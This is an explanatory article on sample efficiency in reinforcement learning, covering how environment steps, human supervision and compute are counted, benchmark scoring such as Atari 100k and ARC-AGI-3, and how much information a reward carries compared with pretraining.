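# Sample efficiency in reinforcement learning and how far human supervision improves it

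## What does sample efficiency mean, and which samples are counted?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error. The agent acts, receives a numerical score for the result, and adjusts its behaviour to raise later scores. Researchers have used it to train programs to play Atari games and Go, control robots, and refine language models. It often takes far more practice than a person would need to learn the same skill. Sample efficiency is the performance an agent reaches for a given amount of practice. Researchers count practice differently, some by single actions and others by whole attempts. They often leave out practice that came before the task, and the measure excludes both the time people spent helping and the computation used to learn more from each attempt.

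### The learning loop

Barto and Dietterich's *Reinforcement Learning and its Relationship to Supervised Learning* describes a person with poor phone reception who walks about, watching the signal indicator, until a call becomes possible. The person's location is the state, a move is the action, and the signal strength at the new spot is the reward. The policy is the rule that picks an action in each state, such as "keep going while the bars rise, otherwise turn". One search, ending in a call or in giving up, is an episode. One action and the observation that follows make up an environment step, the smallest unit of experience that researchers count. In Atari games, a step usually spans four video frames. In most current systems the policy is a neural network, and learning means changing the network so that it picks rewarding actions more often.

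In supervised learning, by contrast, the walker would get a list of neighbourhoods with the best spot in each already marked, and would have to generalise from it. A signal reading rates only the current spot. It doesn't show whether a better one exists or which direction to go. The walker has to try two spots to find out which is better, so some samples unavoidably come from bad spots. In other tasks the rating also comes late. A chess program may get a reward of zero for every move until the game ends, and then a single number for the win, draw or loss.

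A supervised learner also draws its examples from a fixed source, whereas an agent's own actions affect what it encounters next. Barto and Dietterich use driving to show why this matters. A program that copies a good driver has no examples of a car with two wheels off the road, because good drivers don't end up there. One small steering error can therefore put the program in a position it has learned nothing about. An agent that learns by trial and error does run off the road, is penalized for it, and learns from that.

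Methods differ in whether they keep experience after using it. In on-policy learning, the agent updates its policy only from episodes produced by the current version of that policy, then discards them and collects new ones. *FlashRFCL* (Choi, Tao and Christensen, 2026) calls such methods inherently sample-inefficient for this reason. In off-policy learning, the agent can also learn from episodes produced by another policy, such as an earlier version of its own or a person's, and it stores episodes in a replay buffer. *An Invitation to Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) explains that the agent can then learn from the same step many times, so it needs fewer new ones.

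Reuse is limited because the improved policy may favour an action that the buffer does not contain for that state, leaving no data from which to predict the outcome. The overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) treats this as a basic difficulty. Training language models on human feedback has mostly relied on fresh data. According to Lambert's chapter in a book on the subject, also titled *Reinforcement Learning*, the algorithms that made the approach popular update the model from recently generated answers and keep no replay buffer.

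### Where the supervision comes from

An agent can get its guidance from several sources, which make very different demands on people.

| Kind of supervision | What the agent learns from | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| Programmed task reward alone | A score for success from a program or simulator | Write the scoring rule beforehand |
| Task reward plus self-supervised prediction | The same score, plus predictions about the agent's own data, such as the next observation | Write the scoring rule beforehand |
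| Reward-free practice | An intrinsic reward, which the agent computes for itself, for example for reaching unfamiliar states | Nothing during practice; a task reward comes later |
| Demonstrations | Recordings of a person doing the task | Perform the task, usually before training |
| Corrections | Parts of an episode in which a person takes over | Watch the agent and step in |
| Ratings and comparisons | A score for a piece of behaviour, or a choice of the better of two | Judge behaviour without having to perform it |

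Working systems often combine these. Choi and colleagues, for instance, train simulated robots using one demonstration per task and a reward of 1 for success and 0 otherwise.

The word "supervised" causes confusion in this literature because it often doesn't refer to human supervision. In *URLB*, Laskin, Yarats and colleagues (2021) call reinforcement learning supervised when the environment supplies a task reward, and unsupervised when the agent has only an intrinsic reward. In their benchmark of twelve simulated movement and reaching tasks, an agent trains for up to 2 million steps without the task reward, then for 100,000 steps with it. They call the second phase supervised fine-tuning, though no human judges anything in either phase.

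On the same benchmark, the number of steps the agent needs to learn a task depends heavily on which steps are counted. It is 100,000 if counting starts when the task reward appears, and 2.1 million if all the reward-free practice is included. The practice can also reasonably be split between tasks, because the twelve tasks fall into three groups of four and one round of practice can serve a whole group. Counting a quarter of the practice toward each task gives 600,000 steps per task.

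A task reward can also involve human work that is easy to overlook. Someone has to write the scoring rule, and design it carefully for each task if the score is to rise gradually as a robot nears its goal. On a physical robot, there may be no program that can recognise success. In *One Demonstration Is Enough for Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) taught robot arms to insert plugs and hang up clothes hangers with a method that doesn't require people to take over from the robot, but people still labelled the successes and failures by hand.

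### Three budgets

Environment steps, human effort and compute (the arithmetic that acting and learning require) are therefore worth counting separately. Human effort can be measured in minutes of attention or in the number of demonstrations, corrections or judgements. Label efficiency, the counterpart of sample efficiency for judgements, is how well an agent performs for a given number of them.

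The best method depends on which resources are scarce, as an invented example shows. A robot arm that takes ten steps per second has to learn to put a cube in a tray. A plain off-policy method needs 100,000 steps, nearly three hours, and updates its network once per step. A variant with eight updates per step needs only 40,000 steps, a little over an hour, but it makes 320,000 updates and so uses 3.2 times as much compute. If an operator takes over whenever the arm drifts off course, the plain method needs only 20,000 steps and 20,000 updates, fewer of each than either alternative, but the operator has to be there for 33 minutes. A laboratory with one robot and a student free to supervise it would choose the operator. A laboratory with a fast simulator and nobody to supervise would choose the plain method alone, since extra steps take little time and it needs fewer updates than the variant.

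The exchange of steps for compute is real, and fairly regular. Rybkin, Nauman and colleagues (2025), in *Value-Based Deep RL Scales Predictably*, studied off-policy methods that learn to estimate future reward, and varied σ, the number of network updates per environment step. The amount of experience D that an agent needed to reach a fixed score followed the curve

D(σ) ≈ D_min + (β/σ)^α

where D_min, α and β are constants that they estimated from training runs. More updates per step bring D down, but never below the floor D_min, so computing cannot replace all experience. Compute grows with the product of network size, examples per update, σ and D, and in their experiments it rose as σ rose. The trade also takes some care, since raising σ on its own can make an agent worse. Rybkin and colleagues had to lower the learning rate and the number of examples per update along with it.

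Agents that learn a world model, a simulator of the environment in which they can practise without taking real steps, also need extra computation. *Representation Learning Enables Scalable Multitask Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares two agents, each allowed 10 million steps. MR.Q, which doesn't use simulated practice, reached high scores in noticeably less training time than Newt, which has to learn its world model and then run it. A chart of scores against steps would not show that difference in training time.

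Reducing human effort can also increase the number of training steps. Some methods let a robot practise without anyone resetting the scene between attempts, but *E2HiL* (2026) notes that they often lengthen training significantly and gives this as the reason few laboratories have adopted them. Another option is to limit how often the robot asks for help. In *Selective Progress-Aware Querying for Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a robot arm learning to pick up a cube reached 100% success with about half as many queries as one that asked for help constantly. An arm trained without help reached only 61%.

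Researchers do not agree on a unit for human effort, and the choice can make a method look less demanding than it is. *Hierarchical Residual Policy Learning for Real-World Mobile Manipulation with Sparse Human Guidance* (2026) reports that a person controlled the robot for less than 20% of steps on every task, and for 0–3% near the end of training. But a trained operator supervised all of the runs, ready to step in when failure was imminent, so the hours of human attention may not have fallen along with the share of steps.

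### Which budget runs out first

On a physical robot, the samples that matter most are usually the steps. *Preference-Calibrated Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2026) points out that collecting data on such robots is expensive and can be dangerous. A physical arm also can't be copied a thousand times to collect data in parallel. In *Practice Is Not Free*, Telrandhe and Sharma (2026) measure what practice requires on a cheap home-built arm that moves a cube into a tray and back again. For each attempt they log the time, the distance the joints travel (a stand-in for wear) and any call for human help. In the first ten-minute session, the arm made 11 attempts, succeeded in six and needed a person once. Successful attempts took between 18 and 40 seconds. The system cut attempts off at 48 seconds, and failures took up 242 of the 434 seconds of execution.

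Counting attempts would treat all eleven as equal. Telrandhe and Sharma propose instead to value each attempt by the competence it adds minus a weighted sum of the robot time, wear and interruptions it involves, with weights that reflect how much each matters to the operator. The policies in their session were fixed, so the log records what practice requires but not yet how much competence it adds.

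In a simulator, steps are so easy to collect that compute becomes the constraint. Choi and colleagues write that once a graphics processor runs many simulated robots in parallel, the focus shifts from sample efficiency to training time. They therefore report their main result in training time, with average success over 14 simulated robot tasks coming close to 100% within an hour. The simulator also let them start an episode at any point along the demonstration, which on a real robot would require putting the arm and every object back in place each time.

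When nobody can program the reward, human time is the scarce resource. Barto and Dietterich observe that people can often evaluate attempts at tasks they could not perform themselves, and sometimes that evaluation is the only feedback available. For example, no simple check determines whether a written explanation is helpful, so it has to be judged by a person or by a reward model, a network that imitates human judgements. Human time also limits how much people can correct robots. Liu and colleagues note that constant supervision becomes a bottleneck as training runs get longer, because operators tire, react at uneven speed and cost money by the hour.

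### The formal definition

Theorists fix a standard of success in advance and ask how many samples it takes to meet it. Let V* be the expected total reward of the best possible policy, and V the expected total reward of the policy that the algorithm hands over when it stops. Choose a tolerable shortfall ε and a tolerable probability of failure δ. The sample complexity N(ε, δ) is the smallest number of samples that guarantees

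P(V ≥ V* − ε) ≥ 1 − δ.

An algorithm with such a guarantee is "probably approximately correct", or PAC. The guarantee needs δ because the agent may have an unlucky run of experience, and ε because finite experience cannot identify the best policy with complete confidence. Suppose the best policy puts the cube in the tray 95% of the time, and take ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.1. Then a training run must have at least a nine-in-ten chance of producing a policy that succeeds at least 90% of the time.

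Steier's *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces the idea to Leslie Valiant's work on supervised classification, which Strehl, Li and Littman later adapted to sequences of decisions. In nearly all the results that Steier surveys, N grows in proportion to 1/ε² and to the logarithm of 1/δ. In these results, halving ε quadruples the number of samples, while cutting δ from 0.1 to 0.01 only doubles it. *Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses a less demanding standard, the best policy within some chosen class, which makes the goal a direct extension of the one in supervised learning.

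The formula does not specify what counts as a sample. *Curious Explorer* (2021) allows either episodes or time steps. Steier counts episodes. *List Replicable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) counts time steps across all episodes or, if the learner has a simulator it can query for any state and action, the number of queries. The choice of unit can change the count greatly. With the limit of 300 steps per episode that Liu and colleagues use, a thousand episodes can contain up to 300,000 steps. A simulator also makes the learner's task easier, because the learner can try an action in a state without first having to reach it.

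An older definition, proposed by Sham Kakade in 2003, counts the time steps at which the agent's current policy falls more than ε short of the best, whenever they occur. *Incremental Model-based Learners With Formal Learning-Time Guarantees* (2012) prefers this version. Kakade's definition suits an agent that has to work while it learns, because periods of good performance add nothing to the count even if the agent is still learning. The PAC version suits an agent that finishes training before it is put to use.

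Compute plays only a minor role in this theory. *Incremental Model-based Learners With Formal Learning-Time Guarantees* calls an algorithm "efficient" only if its computation per step also stays below a polynomial bound. None of these definitions includes human effort, so they would count a demonstration or a correction as data that took no effort to provide.

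## How are steps, human effort and compute measured?

Researchers usually measure sample efficiency in one of two ways. They give every method the same number of environment steps and compare the scores, or they set a target score and count the steps each method needs to reach it, as Rybkin and colleagues did for their curve.

Comparing scores after a fixed number of steps can rank methods differently from comparing the steps needed to reach a target score. Suppose method A reaches a score of 60 within 50,000 steps and never improves further, while method B scores 40 after 100,000 steps, 60 after 200,000 and 90 after 400,000. With a budget of 100,000 steps, A leads by 60 to 40. With a target of 80, B ranks higher because A never reaches the target and so has no step count. But B would lead with a budget of 400,000 steps, and A would lead with a target of 50, so the choice of budget or target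 matters as much as the type of measurement.

### Atari 100k and the human-normalised score

Atari 100k, a benchmark of 26 video games introduced by Łukasz Kaiser and colleagues, limits an agent to 100,000 steps in each game, or 400,000 video frames. Kim (2026), in *Probing the Impact of Scale on Data-Efficient, Generalist Transformer World Models*, puts this at roughly two hours of human play. Early deep-learning agents trained on 200 million frames per game, which is 500 times as many and equals about 38 days of continuous play.

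Frames and steps are easy to confuse. Kim gives the budget as 400,000 "environmental frames" in one passage and 400,000 "environmental steps" in another, so a reader comparing figures across papers can be off by a factor of four.

Raw scores can't be averaged across games, because one game awards points singly and another by the thousand. Researchers therefore rescale them:

human-normalised score = (agent − random) / (human − random)

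Random play then scores 0 and the reference human scores 1, or 100%. Here is the calculation for an agent on three of the games, using published reference scores.

| Game | Random play | Reference human | Agent | Human-normalised score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 1.7 | 30.5 | 17 | 15.3 / 28.8 = 53% |
| Boxing | 0.1 | 12.1 | 75 | 74.9 / 12 = 624% |
| Battle Zone | 2,360 | 37,187.5 | 4,880 | 2,520 / 34,827.5 = 7% |

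The mean is about 228% and the median about 53%. The agent scores below the reference human in two of the three games, even though the mean alone suggests it is more than twice as good as a person. The mean is high because of Boxing, where the human beat random play by only 12 points, so each extra point adds more than 8 percentage points to the agent's score. The median avoids this problem but can miss large changes in performance. It would stay at 53% if the agent's Battle Zone score doubled or fell to the level of random play.

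The interquartile mean is a compromise between the mean and the median. Researchers pool the normalised scores from all training runs on all games, discard the lowest quarter and the highest quarter, and average the rest. If eight runs score 5%, 7%, 30%, 50%, 55%, 60%, 90% and 620%, their mean is 115%, but their interquartile mean, the average of the middle four, is 49%. A single extreme score no longer dominates the result, and an improvement in any of the middle runs still raises it. However, the low scores it discards tend to come from the hardest games, so progress on those games may not raise the interquartile mean.

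A normalised score also depends on who or what supplied the reference score. Kim reports a median of 0.770 for agents trained inside a learned simulator, on a scale where 1 is the score of another program, not a person.

### How much of a difference is luck?

Training depends on chance because a neural network starts from random numbers and much of an agent's early behaviour is random. Researchers therefore repeat each run with several seeds, the numbers that fix these random choices, and report a confidence interval around the average. *NASDAQ* (Liu, Liang and colleagues, 2026) uses five seeds and a 95% bootstrap interval. To compute this interval, a program draws five scores at random from the original five, allowing repeats, and averages them. It does this many times and keeps the range that holds the middle 95% of the averages.

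Liu, Liang and colleagues tested two methods on a simulated hopping robot. OFENet, which learns partly by predicting observations, averaged 2,853 points (bootstrap interval 1,837 to 3,637), and MR.Q averaged 2,699 (2,245 to 3,179). The intervals overlap, and five runs of each method could not settle which was better. On a simulated four-legged robot, OFENet averaged 8,156 points and MR.Q 7,514, and the intervals did not overlap. However, bootstrap intervals based on only five scores are often too narrow, because the bootstrap can only resample those scores.

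Some error figures measure variation between test episodes rather than between training runs. In *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong*, Lu, Xia and colleagues (2026) rebuilt five Atari agents, trained each once and tested each over 20 episodes of Pong. STORM averaged 18.7 points with a standard deviation of 1.6, compared with its published score of 11.0. Different test procedures may explain part of the difference. The standard deviation describes how one trained agent's score varied from episode to episode, so it can't be used to estimate how much a second training run might differ from the first.

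### ARC-AGI-3: counting actions against people's

Atari scores measure how well an agent plays compared with a person. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) instead compares how many actions each needs. The benchmark consists of puzzle games on a 64 by 64 grid of coloured cells. Players get no instructions and have to discover what the controls do and what the goal is. The actions they take to find this out count in full, but reasoning and tool calls do not count, however long they take. *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (2026) notes that restarting a level also counts as an action.

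For each level that an agent completes in *a* actions, against a human baseline of *h*, the score is

level score = (h / a)²

Under ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology*, if the baseline for a level is 10 actions, an agent that takes 10 scores 100%, one that takes 20 scores 25%, and one that takes 100 scores 1%. Each level's score is capped at 115% so that one lucky shortcut can't make up for poor play elsewhere. Each level is weighted by its number, so later levels count more. In a game of five levels, an agent that matched the baseline on the first and then got stuck would score 1/15, or 6.7%. In its official tests, ARC Prize stops an agent that has used five times as many actions as the human baseline. Finishing the level at that point would earn only 4%, so the cut-off has little effect on the score.

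The baseline comes from ten people who have never seen the game. The foundation ranks those who finished a level by their number of actions and takes the upper median, for example third place out of five. The Decoder, a news site, reported at launch that the baseline was the second-best of the ten players, a stricter standard that would give the same play a lower score. Even the upper median is fairly demanding, because it excludes everyone who failed the level. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average human tester would score 48%.

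In March 2026 the foundation tested models with one short prompt and no tools, carrying each reply over to the next turn. It now uses two harnesses, which are programs that pass the game to the model and manage its memory. The Standard harness keeps only the notes the model selects to carry forward. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between turns and condenses long conversations.

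| Date | Model | Setup | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Short prompt, no tools | 0.50% |
| March 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Short prompt, no tools | 0.40% |
| March 2026 | GPT-5.4 | Short prompt, no tools | 0.20% |
| March 2026 | Grok 4.20 | Short prompt, no tools | 0.10% |
| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | Standard harness | 70.3% |
| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | Provider Adapter | 100% |
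| November 2026 | Gemini 4 Carbon | Not stated | 99.09% |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | Not stated | 97.72% |

The last three scores come from ARC Prize's list of results, which does not name the harness. However, *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra reached 100% with the Provider Adapter. The model's Standard score comes from an ARC Prize post that Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. Even without the adapter, the best scores rose from below 1% to at least 70% in eight months.

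The harness still makes a large difference. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra, the predecessor of GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 62.7% on the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter. Many reports compare the 99.9% with the 7.8% scored by an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol. As TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out, the 7.8% came from the Standard harness, so it should be compared with the 62.7%.

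With the adapter, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. But the 99.9% run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $340 each, while ARC Prize paid its human testers roughly $13 per game attempted and $5 more for each one completed.

### Measuring human effort

*A Scoping Review and Experimental Study on Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Coroiu, Vogt and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 20 studies in which people gave feedback to robots. Eight studies counted the data points collected, which was the most common measure of that feedback. Five measured mental load, usually with the NASA TLX, a questionnaire on which people rate how demanding a task was. Only one study examined when people gave their feedback.

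Human effort depends on how long each label takes as well as how many there are. Suppose one team collects 1,200 comparisons at 15 seconds each and another records 50 demonstrations at two minutes each. The comparisons take five hours and the demonstrations one hour and 40 minutes, so the first team has 24 times as many labels but has used only three times as many hours. Neither figure measures how much the agent learned from each label, which determines whether the effort was worthwhile.

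Labels also vary in quality. In a virtual-reality experiment, Coroiu and colleagues had people give feedback on how a robot moved around them, some when prompted and others whenever they chose. Volunteered feedback matched people's sense of safety better. Reporting only the number of responses would leave out this difference.

When a person corrects a robot, a study needs to report both the share of steps under human control and the hours the person spent watching, because the operator can take on a second robot only if they can watch both at once. Neither figure measures strain, and 20 minutes of last-second corrections may be more tiring than an hour of rating videos. A questionnaire can measure strain, although it relies on people's own impressions.

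### Measuring compute

The number of network updates per environment step is easy to report and doesn't depend on the machine. But it doesn't reflect the size of the network, and updating a huge network takes far more arithmetic than updating a small one. Processor-hours do reflect network size, but a new chip does far more arithmetic in an hour than an old one, so the hardware needs to be reported too. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) gives both the time and the hardware for its score of 75.56 on ARC-AGI-3's public competition leaderboard, which took nine hours on a single RTX PRO 6000 graphics card.

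For language models, researchers often count tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes. Token counts work well for comparing two setups of one model. For example, ARC Prize found that on the games GPT-6 Astra solved with both harnesses, the Provider Adapter runs used 49% fewer tokens. Token counts are less useful for comparing different models, because a larger model does more arithmetic per token. Prices allow a rough comparison across models, but they also reflect what a company chooses to charge.

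Using more computation per step can reduce the total. On the Standard harness, GPT-6 Astra cost $48,090 and scored 38.6% at medium reasoning effort, but cost $26,098 and scored 62.7% at maximum effort, probably because a model wastes fewer moves when it thinks longer about each one.

Compute can also limit which agents a study compares. When Lu and colleagues extended their comparison from Pong to all 26 Atari games, they left out DIAMOND, one of their five agents, because running it would have taken too much computation.

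### What headline figures leave out

Besides reward-free practice, a step count can omit the training of the program that produced the data. Kim's simulators learn from exactly 100,000 steps per game, the Atari 100k budget, which is about two hours of play. But those steps are recordings of an expert program that had already trained for hundreds of millions of interactions. This is reasonable for studying how a simulator's size affects its accuracy, which is Kim's purpose, but the results don't show that an agent starting from nothing could do as well with the same budget.

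Language models start with even more prior knowledge. ARC-AGI-3 counts the actions a model takes once it starts a game, but not its earlier training on a vast amount of text and possibly on similar puzzles. The foundation tries to keep specially prepared systems off its official leaderboard, but it can't inspect what companies train on. It found a hint of earlier exposure when Gemini 3's reasoning on a previous ARC test used the benchmark's numbering of colours, which the prompt had not mentioned.

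Step counts can also leave out the data used for tuning. Lu and colleagues designed an extra training signal to help simulators keep track of the ball in Pong. They tried three strengths of the signal with three seeds on each of five architectures, 45 training runs in all, and kept the settings that led to the best play in the real game. The simulators learned from 100,000 recorded steps, which don't include the real games used to choose between settings.

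The same signal depended on human knowledge, since the researchers had to decide that the ball was what mattered. Hand-built rewards and harnesses similarly put human knowledge into an agent. In one ARC-AGI-3 game, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% without a harness and 97.1% with one that researchers had designed around a few of the public games. In another game, it scored 0% with and without the harness. The action count doesn't include the researchers' work, and the second result suggests that such work can help in some games but not others.

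Resetting a real robot's workspace can take hours of human effort, even in a study that reports no demonstrations or corrections. If a person needs 30 seconds to put the objects back after each attempt, 1,000 attempts require more than eight hours of resetting.

Failed seeds matter most to people who want to use a method rather than publish it. If a method needs 100,000 steps per run and three runs in five produce a working policy, a laboratory that repeats runs until one succeeds should expect to use about 167,000 steps. On a physical robot, each failed run also adds wear and supervision.

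## How much can an agent learn from one reward?

A step count measures how much an agent has practiced, but not how much it could have learned from each attempt. According to information theory, an agent that finds out only whether it succeeded receives at most one bit of information per attempt on average, and far less if it nearly always fails. People often use this limit to explain why reinforcement learning needs so many samples. The limit is correct, but it applies to the information the agent receives, which can differ greatly from what the agent learns.

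### Seeing the answer or hearing "wrong"

A bit is the information in the result of one fair coin toss. An event to which the learner gave probability p carries −log2(p) bits when it happens, so unlikely events carry more. Suppose a language model has to name the capital of Australia and gives the right word a probability of p. In supervised learning the model sees the word and receives −log2(p) bits. In reinforcement learning it has to guess, and then hears only "right" or "wrong". It guesses right with probability p, its pass rate, so the information it receives per guess averages

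H(p) = −p log2(p) − (1 − p) log2(1 − p).

The first term covers the successes and the second the failures.

| Pass rate | Shown the right answer | Told right or wrong (average) | Attempts per success (average) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 16.6 bits | 0.0002 bits | 100,000 |
| 1 in 100 | 6.6 bits | 0.08 bits | 100 |
| 1 in 2 | 1 bit | 1 bit | 2 |
| 9 in 10 | 0.15 bits | 0.47 bits | 1.1 |

A model that picks at random from 100,000 words starts in the top row and would need about 300,000 guesses for a 95% chance of picking the right word at least once.

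On average, seeing the right answer carries at least as much information as a verdict on a guess, because anyone who knows the answer can work out whether the guess was right. The bottom row appears to contradict this because it compares a single case with an average. The 0.15 bits is what the model receives from seeing the answer if its favourite turns out to be right. If its probabilities are accurate, some other answer is right one time in ten, and seeing that answer carries much more. Averaged over both cases, seeing the answer carries at least 0.47 bits. With only two possible answers, the two kinds of feedback carry the same amount. With three answers that the model rates at 50%, 30% and 20%, seeing the right one carries 1.49 bits on average, against 0.91 for a verdict on a guess.

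The comparison looks worse for reinforcement learning on a logarithmic scale of pass rates, which gives each tenfold rise the same space. Verdicts then carry a useful amount of information only in the last tenfold rise, from 10% to 100%, and very little in the four before it, from 0.001% to 10%. The argument for this scale is that each tenfold rise takes about the same amount of training, but that is doubtful because the scaling laws for language models describe how prediction error falls, not how pass rates rise. On a logarithmic scale of error rates, going from 90% to 99% correct would take as much space as going from 0% to 90%. Still, an agent learning a hard task from scratch fails almost every time and learns almost nothing from its failures.

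The one-bit limit is an average, so a single rare success can carry much more. A one-in-a-million success carries about 20 bits, but the agent needs a million attempts on average to find it. Similarly, in the top row of the table, 100,000 attempts yield about 18 bits in total, close to what the model would get from seeing the answer once. A person who demonstrates a solution gives the agent a success without the failed attempts, which is a good reason to expect demonstrations to save steps.

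Verdicts also carry little information when an agent nearly always succeeds. At a pass rate of 99%, a verdict carries 0.08 bits on average, so making a good agent more reliable can also be slow. Programs that learn a board game by playing against themselves avoid both extremes, because the opponent improves at the same rate and the chance of winning stays near one half.

### Longer episodes

Each attempt so far has been a single word. In the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord applies the argument to episodes of thousands of tokens. He starts with pretraining, in which a language model learns to predict the next token in a large body of text. Identifying one token from a vocabulary of 50,000 to 100,000 takes about 16 bits if the model knows nothing. Knowing how common each token is reduces this to about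 11 bits, and a well-trained model that has read the preceding text gains about 3 bits from seeing the next token.

In reinforcement learning, the model writes a whole chain of reasoning before it gets a verdict, which carries at most one bit of information. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, wrote about 12,000 tokens per problem on a mathematics competition in its first version and about 23,000 in a later one. At those lengths, a verdict provides less than one bit per 10,000 tokens. For software tasks that take a person an hour and a half, Ord guesses that a model writes about a million tokens, which would mean less than one bit per million. By these figures, pretraining provides between 30,000 and 3 million times as much information per token. Ord himself puts the difference at a factor of 1,000 to 1,000,000 per hour of training.

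Ord is careful about what follows from this. The figures are ceilings, and a model may absorb much less than it receives in either kind of training. A reward with many possible values could carry more than one bit, although he doubts that a model could extract more than a few useful ones. The bits also differ in value, since success at a task is nearly always worth knowing about and the exact wording of a hasty comment on a web forum rarely is. His best guess is that reinforcement learning makes models very good at the tasks they practise but adds less breadth than pretraining did. A constant shortage of information would also multiply the compute needed for any given result by a constant, so it can't by itself explain the steeply diminishing returns that Ord reports in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*

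A long episode also makes it harder to tell which part went wrong. *On-Policy Distillation*, by the AI company Thinking Machines, gives the example of a model that answers "21" to a math problem and learns that this is wrong, but not whether it did the operations in the wrong order or made an arithmetic error. A stronger model that grades every token can supply that detail.

### One number and millions of weights

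One reward can change every weight in a network, which seems hard to square with a limit of one bit. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* (2025) explains why there is no contradiction. The argument concerns policy-gradient methods, the family most often used on language models, which make successful episodes more likely and failed ones less likely. The update from one episode is

G = S × A.

S is the direction in which to change the weights to make the episode more likely. A, the advantage, is the reward minus the average reward for attempts at the same problem. The agent can compute S from its own behaviour before anyone scores it, so S contains no information about which behaviour earns reward. All of that information enters through A. If A can take B different values, then

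information about the reward in G ≤ H(A) ≤ log2(B).

The limit is O(1) bits per episode, meaning it doesn't depend on the length of the episode or the size of the network.

When an agent attempts the same problem several times, the right-or-wrong rewards often carry less than one bit each. Suppose a mathematics problem has one right answer, and 32 attempts produce eight different answers. Either one of the eight is right or none is, so there are only nine possible outcomes. Together, the 32 rewards carry at most log2(9), or about 3.2 bits, rather than 32.

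Thinking Machines acknowledges that the proof has limits. If the starting policy never earns any reward, A is always zero and the agent learns nothing. The proof's bound on learning may apply only to policy gradients. An agent that builds a world model learns from every observation as well as from the reward, so it could learn far more from the same episode.

### How small can the update be?

If reinforcement learning delivers so little information, what a model learns from it should fit into very little storage. Low-rank adapters (LoRA) can test this because they leave the original network unchanged and train a small set of extra weights. For Llama-3.1-8B, a model with 8 billion weights, the smallest standard adapter has 3 million. Thinking Machines trained this adapter on about 10,000 mathematics problems with 32 attempts at each, which could deliver at most 320,000 bits. Training the adapter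 worked as well as training every weight in the model. In supervised training on larger datasets, small adapters did worse than full training once the data exceeded their capacity.

That test was lenient because, at the commonly used estimate of 2 bits per weight, 3 million weights hold about 6 million bits, nearly 20 times the ceiling. Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) trained far fewer numbers in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*. They combined fixed random matrices and trained only the numbers that set how much of each matrix to add, sharing those numbers across the network's layers. With 13 trained numbers, reinforcement learning raised a Qwen model with 7 billion weights from 76% to 91% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Supervised training of the same 13 numbers reached only 83%. With 120 numbers, reinforcement learning reached 95% and supervised training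 84%. The training run produced about 90,000 verdicts, but the 13 numbers took up 26 bytes and so could hold no more than 208 bits.

The size of that gain is uncertain, because the paper also lists a score of 88.2% for the same untrained model, from another group's tests. From that baseline, training 13 numbers adds less than four points. The results on harder problems are more convincing. Across six mathematics benchmarks, the untrained model averaged 40.3%, the model with 13 trained numbers 50.1%, and the model with all 7.6 billion weights trained 55.2%. Training 13 numbers therefore produced about two-thirds of the gain from training all the weights.

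Much of the knowledge was probably already in the model. Morris and colleagues suggest that training may mainly have changed the model's style, for example by making it write longer solutions. Llama models needed about ten times as many trained parameters as Qwen models to reach the same score, and Llama barely improved with fewer than five. Qwen may have seen similar problems in pretraining.

*Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* (Akgül, Kannan and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in the text that models write. It compared four models before and after reinforcement learning, and the preferred token had changed at only 1–4% of positions. The new token was almost always among the original model's top five choices, and the changes clustered where the original model had been unsure. Swapping in the trained model's choices at those positions made the original model as accurate as the trained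 one. This was nearly guaranteed, because the swaps reproduce the trained model's answer almost word for word. The small number of swaps needed is more informative, as is the finding that random swaps at the same positions did not help.

A small update can still be hard to find. The combination of a four-digit lock contains only 13 bits, but someone told only whether each guess is right may need thousands of tries. Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, extended tiny adapters to programming, general knowledge and database queries, and kept 84–97% of the performance of ordinary adapters. They first trained a teacher model with a larger adapter, then had it grade the output of the model with the tiny adapter token by token, rather than relying on reinforcement learning alone. On mathematics, this gave rewards about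 10% higher than training the tiny adapter directly with reinforcement learning for the same number of steps.

Small updates also allow a useful guarantee of how well a trained model will do on new problems. Zhu and colleagues prove a lower bound on that score, using the "probably approximately correct" framework that theorists use for sample complexity. The gap between the training score and the guaranteed score grows roughly with the square root of the update's size in bits divided by the number of training problems. With 10,000 problems and 95% confidence, a 208-bit update gives a gap of about 9 percentage points, provided the researchers score many answers per problem. For an adapter of 3 million 16-bit weights, the gap is far above 100 points, so the bound guarantees nothing.

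### Few bits, well aimed

The strong results from such small updates suggest that the number of bits matters less than their relevance to the task. Pretraining teaches a model to predict everything in its texts, most of which is irrelevant to solving a particular problem, while a reward concerns only the task. Morris and colleagues hypothesize that this is why reinforcement learning did better than copying worked solutions when the update was only 13 numbers. A worked solution doesn't mark which of its features matter, so a model that copies it has to store the useful steps along with the incidental wording. With rewards, the useful features correlate with success across many attempts, and the incidental ones average out.

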